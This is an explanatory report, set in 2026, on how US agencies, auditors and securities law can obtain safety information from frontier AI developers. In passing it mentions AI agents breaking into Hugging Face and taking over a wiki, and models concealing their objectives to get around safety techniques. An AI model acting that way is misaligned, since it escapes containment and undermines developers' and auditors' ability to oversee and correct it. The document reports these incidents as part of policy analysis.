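The administration's best argument for its approach is speed. Biden's Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule, but Trump's task force told companies to report incidents within days of the task force learning about the visa applications. The task force could also change its position quickly, as it did on liability, without months of public comment.

Flexibility is useful when nobody knows what the next incident will look like. Officials who can phone a developer don't have to wait for an incident to meet a legal definition, and the Hugging Face hack did not meet the one in SB 53. Keeping the NSA's hacking test classified also makes sense, because publishing it could show foreign governments what the agency can detect or help developers train their models to score below the threshold.

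Vice President JD Vance said he would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that one of the task force's purposes is to prevent "overregulation". A cooperative company may explain an incident more fully in a private call than its lawyers would allow in a sworn answer.

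*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards. Stockbrokers have long had such organizations, which work partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises them and federal law requires most brokers to join. Without a statute, an AI version could not make a developer join or answer questions.

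### Secret rules and missing judges

An official said in early August that the framework for early access was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the administration did not publish it. In October Conner was still asking which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because the UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models. The need to protect a classified benchmark does not explain withholding the rest of the framework from the public.

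Vague rules also make favoritism harder to detect. If the law sets a penalty for late reports, outsiders can compare how the government treats different companies. The task force has set no penalties, so it could punish a critic and forgive an ally for the same delay without breaking its own rules. It could also do nothing about a serious incident.

A developer would struggle to get a judge to review the arrangement. Courts usually review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a request that a company may lawfully decline has none. The June order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use threats of regulatory action to punish or suppress speech. A developer could rely on that case if officials wanted it to stop lobbying,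 but probably not if they only wanted its incident reports.

Congress might have had better access if Commerce had collected the information formally. Export law requires Commerce to give information it obtains to a relevant congressional committee if the chair or the senior minority member asks. This is one of the few ways the minority can get companies' information without winning a vote. The requirement may not cover a company's voluntary report to the White House.

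Freedom-of-information law does not cover presidential staff whose only job is to advise the President. If the task force falls into that category, the public generally cannot request its records until January 2034, five years after Trump leaves office. Agencies such as the NSA are subject to the law but can withhold classified information and trade secrets.

The Democrats who take over the committees in January 2027 can also subpoena the developers for copies of whatever they sent to the White House. A President would find it harder to block that subpoena than a demand for his own staff's records.

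### What the next President would inherit

The next President could end the framework on day one by revoking the June order, as Trump did with Biden's, and could just as easily disband the task force or ignore the accord. Companies would then have no federal duty to keep reporting, because the White House never created one. The President could also keep the arrangement and use it for different purposes, since a Democrat who wanted other information could threaten export controls just as effectively.

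Some of the practical changes might last. A developer that has hired auditors and built better logs may keep them because its customers or insurers expect it to. NIST's definition of a control incident could also remain in use after the task force ends if states or courts adopt it.

The administration has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine, but officials discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first formal meeting. The task force gave itself 120 days from that meeting, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. That deadline falls almost six weeks after Democrats take control of Congress. Any law requiring incident reports would need their votes, as well as Trump's signature or enough support to override his veto.

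## What auditors could see of the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements give two government auditors a reason to look at the companies' records. The Defense Department's inspector general (IG) works inside the department, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. Both can read most of the Pentagon's files, but they have less power over records that only the companies hold. Neither appears to have published an audit of the four agreements.

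### Two hundred million dollars or two million

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype, a form that frees the Pentagon from most of the rules for ordinary government purchases. It is not a contract in the usual legal sense, although the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), described the deals as "contract awards". Jack Poulson, who writes about military technology, reports that Anthropic's agreement took the same form and that such deals do not have to be listed on USASpending.gov, the public database of federal spending. Google's and xAI's agreements were probably similar, but the announcement is not enough to confirm this.

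The $200 million headline figure for OpenAI's agreement is a ceiling. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the start (Breaking Defense, 2025). HigherGov's procurement database entry *HQ08832590012*, last updated in March 2026, still lists a maximum value of $1,999,999, one dollar more than the original figure, and shows that the Pentagon moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. The other $198 million presumably depends on options that the Pentagon had not used. The gap between the ceiling and the committed amount affects GAO's access, because some of its rights depend on how much an agreement pays.

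The dispute that led to Anthropic's supply-chain designation disrupted its two-year agreement. In February 2026, President Trump also told every agency to stop using the company's products. A federal judge in California ruled in August that both actions were unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September. Meanwhile, OpenAI won another contract to supply models for classified operations, according to LexisNexis.

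### What the inspector general can demand

Congress created inspectors general in 1978 to look for waste and fraud inside federal agencies, and gave the Defense Department one in 1982. Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general is entitled to see all records available to the agency that relate to its programs. Secrecy laws do not override this right unless Congress has expressly limited the inspector general's access.

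The Pentagon's files cover security reviews as well as bills. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government separately certified Claude for sensitive unclassified work. The paperwork from these reviews probably describes the company's security in some detail, and the IG could read the Pentagon's share without asking Anthropic for anything.

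An IG can also subpoena documents from a private company if they are necessary for the IG's work, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The Defense Department's IG can subpoena testimony as well, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. That IG could therefore require an OpenAI engineer to answer questions under oath about a prototype for the Pentagon.

Courts have read the IG's subpoena power broadly. In *United States v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation*, a 1986 appeals court decision available on OpenJurist, Pentagon contract auditors had asked Westinghouse for reports by its internal auditors. The company refused, and the IG subpoenaed them. Westinghouse argued that the IG was only using his power on behalf of auditors who lacked it, but the court enforced the subpoena because the IG had a legitimate purpose of his own. An AI developer's internal safety review is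 fairly close to those reports.

The IG's subpoena power has a limit. In 1993, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a subpoena from the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board, a federal pension agency, who wanted to audit a railroad's compliance with payroll-tax rules. The court reasoned that checking employers' compliance was the ordinary work of the agencies that ran the program, while the IG's job was to check on the agency. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon's IG could investigate whether OpenAI delivered what it promised, but could not use the agreement to carry out continuing safety inspections of the company.

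The Secretary of Defense may also prohibit his own IG from carrying out an audit or issuing a subpoena, according to the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*. This power applies when the audit or subpoena requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence matters or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Secretary must first determine that the prohibition is necessary to protect the country's security interests. The IG then has 30 days to tell Congress, and the Secretary has another 30 days to give his reasons.

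That exception could cover much of the military's use of AI. OpenAI's agreement includes prototypes for "warfighting", and Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Hegseth could probably have blocked an audit of either, but Congress would have found out.

### What GAO can demand

GAO also has broad access to agencies' records, but enforcing it takes longer. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets GAO's head, the Comptroller General, send a formal request to an agency that stalls. The agency's head then has 20 days to respond. If GAO still has not seen the record, it can report the refusal to the President and Congress, wait another 20 days and then sue. A formal request to Hegseth in early January 2027 could lead to a lawsuit in mid-February.

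Three exceptions prevent such a lawsuit:

- The record concerns activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.
- Another statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to GAO.
- The President or his budget director certifies that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations, and the record is of a kind that freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold, such as internal deliberations.

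GAO has much less power than an IG to obtain records from private companies. It can subpoena a company's records only if a law or an agreement with the company already gives it access to them, so its access can depend heavily on the wording of the company's deal with the government.

Most ordinary contracts that the government negotiates include a clause that lets GAO examine records directly related to the contract. The Supreme Court interpreted this clause narrowly in *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983). Merck had sold drugs to the Pentagon and the Veterans Administration at fixed prices, and GAO wanted to know what the drugs had cost to make. The Court let GAO see records of direct manufacturing costs, but not general records of research, marketing and administration. Merck had developed the drugs for all its customers, and the Court did not think a few government sales entitled GAO to inspect its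 whole business. Frontier developers also spread the cost of research across all their customers, so they could make the same argument.

### The rule for prototype agreements

Other transactions fall outside the ordinary contract rules, so Congress wrote a separate audit rule for them. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires a GAO audit clause in any prototype agreement that provides for total payments of more than $5 million. The clause must cover every party to the agreement and anyone else who takes part in the work. Pentagon regulations limit the clause to records that directly pertain to the agreement.

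It is unclear whether OpenAI's agreement needed the clause. It did if the agreement "provides for" the $200 million in the announcement. If the agreement provides only for the $2 million in the database, the Pentagon would not have had to add the clause until it exercised larger options. A second OpenAI agreement is below the threshold. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, agreed to pay the company $3.5 million for what HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists as "AI platform training".

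Even if an agreement exceeds $5 million, a company may be exempt from the clause if it has signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year. Congress wanted the exemption to attract companies that do not usually sell to the military and might dislike its paperwork. Google has sold to federal agencies for years, so it would probably not qualify. OpenAI signed through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, which might have qualified if it had no earlier government business. But the parent company builds the models, so it probably also takes part in the work and would have needed its own exemption.

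If a company's only government deals in the previous year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, GAO can examine only the types of records that those deals let the government see. The head of the Pentagon's contracting office can also waive the clause in the public interest, but must give Congress and GAO the reasons before signing. Members of Congress could therefore check whether the Pentagon waived it for any of the four companies.

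The clause lets GAO examine a company's records until three years after the final payment. If Anthropic's agreement had the clause and the Pentagon made its last payment in February 2026, GAO could examine the company's records until February 2029, a few weeks into the next President's term, despite the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

A dollar threshold sensibly spares small suppliers from audits, but it is a poor guide to which AI systems need one. A $2 million prototype can use the same model as a $200 million one. AI companies have also set low prices to gain government customers. In August 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1.

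### An invoice, a safety test and an unreleased model

The table applies these rules to records that an auditor might want from one of the four companies.

| Record | Defense Department IG | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice sent to the Pentagon | Yes, from the Pentagon's files | Yes, from the Pentagon's files |
| The report of a safety test done for the Pentagon | Yes, unless the Secretary blocks the audit | Yes, unless one of the three exceptions applies |
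| The company's own logs of that test | By subpoena | Only if the agreement has an audit clause |
| An internal test of an unreleased commercial model | By subpoena, if it bears on a Pentagon program | Very unlikely |

Auditors can easily get the invoice, but it may contain little information. OpenAI's agreement is for a fixed amount, so the invoice might show only that the company had reached a payment milestone. It would not need to list the engineers' hours or the computing power used.

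An auditor would learn more from a safety test done for the Pentagon. Suppose OpenAI tested whether a prototype would follow an order to stop, and sent the Pentagon a ten-page summary. The IG and GAO could normally both read the summary, but they would need the full logs to find out whether OpenAI had left out failed attempts. The IG could subpoena the logs from OpenAI, while GAO would first have to find an audit clause in the agreement.

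An auditor who wanted to know whether the military had used Claude for mass surveillance would learn little by subpoenaing Anthropic. The California court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits on that use. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon or the contractors that run Claude for it would have the evidence, and the Secretary could try to keep it from his inspector general on national security grounds.

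The internal test of an unreleased model is the hardest record to get and the most relevant to the incidents of 2026. GAO would almost certainly fail to get it. Even if the agreement had an audit clause, OpenAI could cite *Merck* to argue that its general research had no direct connection with the agreement.

The IG would have had a better chance of obtaining OpenAI's records. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was in force throughout the summer when its models broke into Hugging Face. The IG could have argued that the Pentagon needed to know whether a supplier of military prototypes could contain its own agents, especially if it tested those prototypes on the same systems. The connection would have been stronger if the Pentagon was using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. A court would probably have enforced a demand for records about shared test systems, but it might have refused to enforce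 one for every log of OpenAI's unreleased research model.

Suspected fraud would make the connection easier to prove. If a company told the Pentagon that its models could not get around their controls, but its own tests showed that they could, the IG could seek those tests as evidence of a false statement. Like the FTC's power over deceptive advertising, the IG's power to obtain records would depend partly on what the company had promised.

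In its next negotiations, the Pentagon could remove much of this uncertainty by asking each supplier to accept a clause that gives GAO access to records of safety tests on any model it provides, including tests run before the sale. GAO could then subpoena those records, because its subpoena power covers records that a company has agreed to show it. This would not need a new law, though companies might refuse or charge more.

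### What the auditors have published

GAO and the inspectors general have published useful work on AI since 2025, mostly about how agencies use it. In July 2025, GAO reported that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In January 2026, the inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to track risks to patients from AI chat tools. Auditors could study both subjects through the agencies' own records and staff.

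In an earlier report, from April 2025, GAO assessed the environmental effects of generative AI and found that developers were generally not reporting details of how much energy and water they used. GAO had to work with estimates because it had no general power to require those details. Information such as a company's electricity bills belongs to the company and is not a record of a government contract.

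None of these reports appears to have relied on records that a frontier developer was compelled to hand over. An IG may have subpoenaed a developer without announcing it, since IGs do not usually publish their subpoenas. But no published audit describes the results of a developer's internal safety tests.

The most detailed public account of the Pentagon's relationship with any of the four companies came from Anthropic's lawsuit. The government had to produce the records behind its decision, including three months of emails in which Dario Amodei and Emil Michael traded draft contract language. The court's order also revealed that the government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo, which it finished after taking two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. An IG could have obtained the same documents without a lawsuit, but might not have been able to publish them.

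### The inspectors general fired in January 2025

The President nominates the inspectors general (IGs) of the largest agencies, the Senate confirms them, and the President can remove them. The Washington Times (2025) recounts that Congress tightened the rules after Trump dismissed two IGs in 2020. Since 2022, a President has had to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an IG, with a detailed reason specific to that person.

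On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". One of them was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who could otherwise have audited the AI agreements the Pentagon made that summer. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, he and seven others sued, arguing that Trump had not given the required notice or reasons.

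Judge Ana Reyes agreed in September 2025 that Trump had violated the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm". Trump could have reinstated them, sent Congress a proper notice and fired them again a month later. Her reasoning is hard to fault, but it means a President who ignores the notice rule may face no consequence beyond a bill for back pay.

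Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the FTC's commissioners. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare for a final decision. *Slaughter* left it unclear which lower-ranking officials Congress may still protect from removal. The first trial court to consider the question upheld such protections (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*). The IGs can also argue that a notice rule only delays a removal.

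An IG's office keeps operating after the IG is fired. In December 2025 the Pentagon's IG office, which an acting head had run for most of the year, published a critical report on Defense Secretary Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss a military strike, though he had declined to be interviewed. The office was therefore still willing to investigate him, at least on a subject that already had Congress's attention.

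Over time, though, a President can choose who runs these offices. By May 2025 Trump had nominated replacements for four of the eight IGs who sued. His choice for the Labor Department was Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. An IG decides which audits to start and which subpoenas to send, so an IG loyal to the President could choose not to examine the AI agreements without breaking any rule.

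### GAO's lawsuit against the Vice President

GAO is more independent than an IG, but a court defeat in 2002 cast doubt on its power to enforce its demands. In 2001, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, senior House Democrats then in the minority, asked it to find out whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met. Cheney refused to provide the records, and Comptroller General David Walker sued him.

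In *Walker v. Cheney*, Judge John Bates dismissed the case without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. A person who sues in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. Bates found that Walker had no personal stake in the records and that any harm to Congress was too vague, since neither chamber had authorized the lawsuit and no committee had subpoenaed the records. GAO did not appeal.

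In 2017 Congress added a sentence to the access law that expressly authorizes the Comptroller General to sue for agency records. This resolves part of Bates's objection, but the Constitution requires a concrete injury, and Congress cannot waive that requirement. GAO does not appear to have tested the provision in court. A company that received a GAO subpoena might raise the same objection, although GAO could reply that the company agreed to the audit when it accepted government money.

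An agency that refuses to give GAO records may face little more than a critical report. That report can still embarrass the agency, and a committee that wants the records can issue its own subpoena. GAO's policy is to give a request from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as one from the chair. A GAO request is therefore one of the few ways the minority can start an inquiry, although the minority can't force an agency to hand over records.

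### Who will lead GAO until 2041?

The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term. Congress can remove the Comptroller General by impeachment, or by a joint resolution for causes such as neglect of duty, but has never done so. The President alone cannot fire the Comptroller General. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court treated the office as part of the legislative branch because Congress controls removal. The Court therefore struck down a law that let the Comptroller General decide on automatic budget cuts, which the justices considered an executive power.

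Under that ruling, GAO can recommend changes based on its findings but not order them. The ruling also protects GAO from the reasoning in *Slaughter*, because the Comptroller General is not the President's subordinate. In May 2025 GAO turned away staff from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, saying that GAO is part of the legislative branch.

The President nominates a new Comptroller General when the office is vacant, as it has been since Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025. Orice Williams Brown, a longtime GAO official, has led the agency since then. By law, a bipartisan panel of congressional leaders recommends at least three candidates, but the President does not have to choose one of them. On November 13, Krawzak (2026) reported in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that the process had failed.

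The timing explains much of the quarrel. The last search for a GAO leader took more than a year, but this time members of Congress got 24 hours to suggest names (Heckman, 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*). Leading Democrats, who had just won both chambers, called the search a "sham". Days later, Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, emerged as Trump's choice. A Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*).

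Ueland was chief of staff to a Senate majority leader and later ran the Republican staff of the Senate Budget Committee. But GAO had repeatedly found that the Trump administration illegally withheld money Congress had approved, and the budget office was central to those disputes. In Federal News Network's *Congress can’t afford to botch the appointment of top government watchdog* (2026), Kristen Brengel of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, urged lawmakers to slow down.

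The law would limit how far a Comptroller General could protect the President. GAO must evaluate a government program when a committee with jurisdiction asks, so Ueland could not simply refuse if the Democrats who take over in January 2027 asked GAO to examine the Pentagon's AI agreements. He would still decide how many people to assign, whether to issue a subpoena, whether to sue, and which studies GAO began on its own initiative.

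Congress can also influence GAO more bluntly, by cutting its budget. In 2025 House Republicans proposed reducing it from about $812 million to $415 million. Congress ultimately kept funding level, but a cut that large would have forced GAO to drop much of its work, whoever led it. A President can veto a spending bill but cannot make Congress give GAO more money, so the new Democratic majorities will be able to offer it some protection.

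A Senate committee approved Ueland's nomination on December 1. Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, was keeping it out of a year-end vote on a large group of nominees. Republicans can still hold a separate vote, and if they confirm Ueland in December, his term will run until 2041. If they do not, the nomination will lapse when the Senate's session ends, and Trump will need some Democratic votes to fill the post.

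## What Anthropic and OpenAI had to disclose to sell shares

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatically faster AI research. It said this in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares, eight days before it set the price for its first public offering. People who buy shares can sue if the company's filing misstates its business or risks. But securities law protects investors, and some dangers that are very serious for everybody else barely affect investors.

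### When the duties begin

A private company can raise billions of dollars with almost no public disclosure. Its investors are mostly funds and large companies, which can negotiate for the information they want, as Microsoft, Amazon and Google did in their deals with AI developers. Private companies are still subject to the law against securities fraud. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had subpoenaed OpenAI and was investigating whether it had misled its investors around the time its board briefly fired Sam Altman. No public case appears to have followed.

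To sell shares to the public, a company must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The statement includes the prospectus, which describes the company to buyers. The company cannot complete the sale until the statement takes effect. Afterward it must file annual and quarterly reports, and a Form 8-K within days of certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of chief executive. Anthropic's first annual report should be due by March 31, 2027.

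Alphabet and Meta have filed such reports for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined them in June 2026 after raising a record $75 billion. Anthropic broke that record in November with an $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

The SEC does not vouch for what a company writes in its prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

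### Confidential drafts

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its own confidential draft a week later (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but had not decided when to go public (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026).

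Congress created this confidential route in 2012 for smaller companies. SEC staff opened it to companies of every size in 2017 and widened it again in March 2025. Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in a single quarter, was far too large to qualify under the 2012 law, so it relied on the staff's policy, which a later SEC could withdraw.

The staff read each draft and send the company comments, such as requests to explain a vague risk or supply a missing fact. The company then revises the draft or disputes the comments. It can also abandon the offering, sometimes without the public hearing about it, as Fortune (2026) noted.

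According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company that goes ahead with an offering must publish its S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it begins a formal road show, the meetings where it pitches its shares. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 and priced its shares 23 days later. Anyone can now compare its drafts to see what changed over the summer. The SEC also publishes its comment letters, but normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means around December 17. The letters may show whether SEC staff pressed the company about safety.

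OpenAI's draft was still secret on September 10, when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) speculated about how both companies' lawyers would word the risk of ending civilization. Outsiders could not know whether OpenAI had told the SEC about its agents' takeover of the German wiki. OpenAI would face much stricter liability for what it wrote about such incidents in a public registration statement than it does for its blog posts.

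Securities law can also lead a company to say less. A company may not promote its shares before it files publicly, and Anthropic's June notice followed an SEC rule that limits such notices to a few basic facts. Ordinary factual announcements are still legal, but a cautious lawyer may advise against publishing anything that could look like promotion, including good news about safety.

### What Anthropic told investors

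*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 describe risks. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models.

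Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure alignment. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe, and that its dispute with the Pentagon could harm its reputation however the lawsuits ended.

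Nolan called these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company trying to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), by contrast, argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The two judgments are compatible because Anthropic's warnings are extreme for a software company but mild compared with the views of its own chief executive. According to Nolan, Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

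Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Investors and safety researchers both want to know this.

In the S-1, Anthropic also explained who would control the company. A company formed by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares or sue but cannot outvote the founders.

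On November 2 Anthropic amended the S-1 to add its third-quarter results. It also filled in the total for its purchase commitments and leases, which it had left blank in October. The total was about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Biden's proposed reporting rule would have required developers to report training runs and clusters to the Commerce Department in confidence. The amendment instead made a dollar figure public, which indicates how much Anthropic plans to expand but not what it will train or when.

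### The threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can reach it in two ways. The first is to have a model that can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further if it continues.

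Anthropic changed its account of this subject twice in 15 days.

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26, 2026 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold. |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold. |

Anthropic based the November 10 determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

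Apparently, nobody outside the company knew about the determination before the filing. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a safety document saying that it did not think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the safety document's statement concerns a single model and the determination concerns the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the safety document would not have learned about the determination, which was the more important news.

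Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal evidence, listed forecasts for future models among the material the company would not let it publish. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

In August, Anthropic had reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the unredacted report that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's wording was literally correct, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

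It is hard to know how much securities law contributed to the November disclosure. Anthropic had said it would soon publish more about acceleration, and might have announced the determination anyway. The news was also partly good for investors, because a company whose research is speeding up may pull ahead of its competitors. It evidently did not deter buyers. On November 17 Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The next day it announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

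Still, the timing and the successive corrections suggest that the law had some effect. Anthropic had to make its prospectus accurate by the day its registration took effect, and it could not put off the subject until its next safety report.

### What counts as material

Most of a company's duties to disclose information to investors cover only "material" facts, a term the Supreme Court defined in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A shareholder complained that TSC had left out facts about how much influence its buyer already had over it. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test that covered any fact a shareholder *might* find important, because companies would then overwhelm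 shareholders with trivial information.

Many important facts about AI concern events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of such an event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied that it was negotiating a merger when it was, and shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher price that the buyer later paid.

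Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its staff estimate three dangers for the coming year. Multiplying the probability of each by the loss to shareholders gives the expected loss:

| Danger | Probability | Loss to shareholders | Expected loss | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government takes its best model off the market | 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| Spies steal its model weights | 2% | $50 billion | $1 billion | 0.1% |
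| Its model causes a disaster that costs the public $5 trillion | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 0.1% |

The disaster's expected cost to the public is $5 billion, but shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion. If nobody could prove that the developer was responsible, and it lost only $50 billion in business, their expected loss would fall to $50 million, or 0.005 percent of the developer's value. The danger to the public would be the same, but the developer would have a much better argument for leaving the risk out of the prospectus.

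Courts do not apply a fixed percentage, and the arithmetic is only a starting point. A reasonable investor might care about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything, or might see a near-miss as evidence of careless management even if it caused no financial loss. A lawyer seeking disclosure would make these arguments, but the company first decides for itself whether it must disclose, as it does under California's SB 53.

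Materiality is especially hard to apply to human extinction. The harm would be so great that even a small probability seems material. But extinction would make all shares worthless, even in companies unrelated to AI, so an investor could not avoid the loss by buying something else. Information about extinction risk is therefore much less useful to people as shareholders, even though it is extremely important to them as potential victims.

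Whether a company must disclose an incident also depends on the company's size. A $10 billion loss is 1 percent of the value of a $1 trillion company but only 0.25 percent of a $4 trillion one. A large company with many other businesses, such as Alphabet, can therefore leave out an AI incident that a smaller developer might have to disclose.

### General warnings and redactions

SEC rules require a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky, and discourage generic warnings. The rules do not require a company to estimate probabilities or publish its test results. Anthropic could therefore leave out how often its models had concealed their objectives in tests, and warn only that they might do so.

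Companies have good reason to warn about every possible risk, because a warning helps them defend themselves if the harm occurs. Readers may therefore struggle to tell which risks in a 94-page list worry the company's own engineers.

The main legal check is that describing a danger as hypothetical may mislead investors if it has already happened. Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that misuse of its users' data could hurt its business, when it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed shareholders to sue over the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

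Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where that decision applies. On November 2, its lawyers revised the warning about acceleration to tell investors about something that had already happened instead of something that might happen. They may have had the Facebook case in mind, or SEC staff may have asked for the change.

A company cannot omit a material fact that the prospectus must contain, even if the fact is a trade secret. It has more freedom with exhibits, such as the important contracts it must attach. Since 2019 it has been able to black out contract terms, such as the price per chip in a cloud deal, without asking the SEC first, if the terms are not material and the company treats them as confidential. SEC staff can ask to see the original and object to the redactions.

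Anthropic redacted parts of METR's findings, but METR's reports are not part of the prospectus, and securities law sets no rules for editing them. An investor could still argue that the missing forecasts were material to the November 10 determination.

### Suing over the prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it needed to include. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the company is liable even if it was careful. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, which gives them a reason to question the company's engineers before the sale.

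Suppose a safety failure that Anthropic should have disclosed came to light, and its shares fell from the offering price of $83 to $73. If every buyer still held their shares, the damages could reach $9.8 billion (980 million shares × $10). Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

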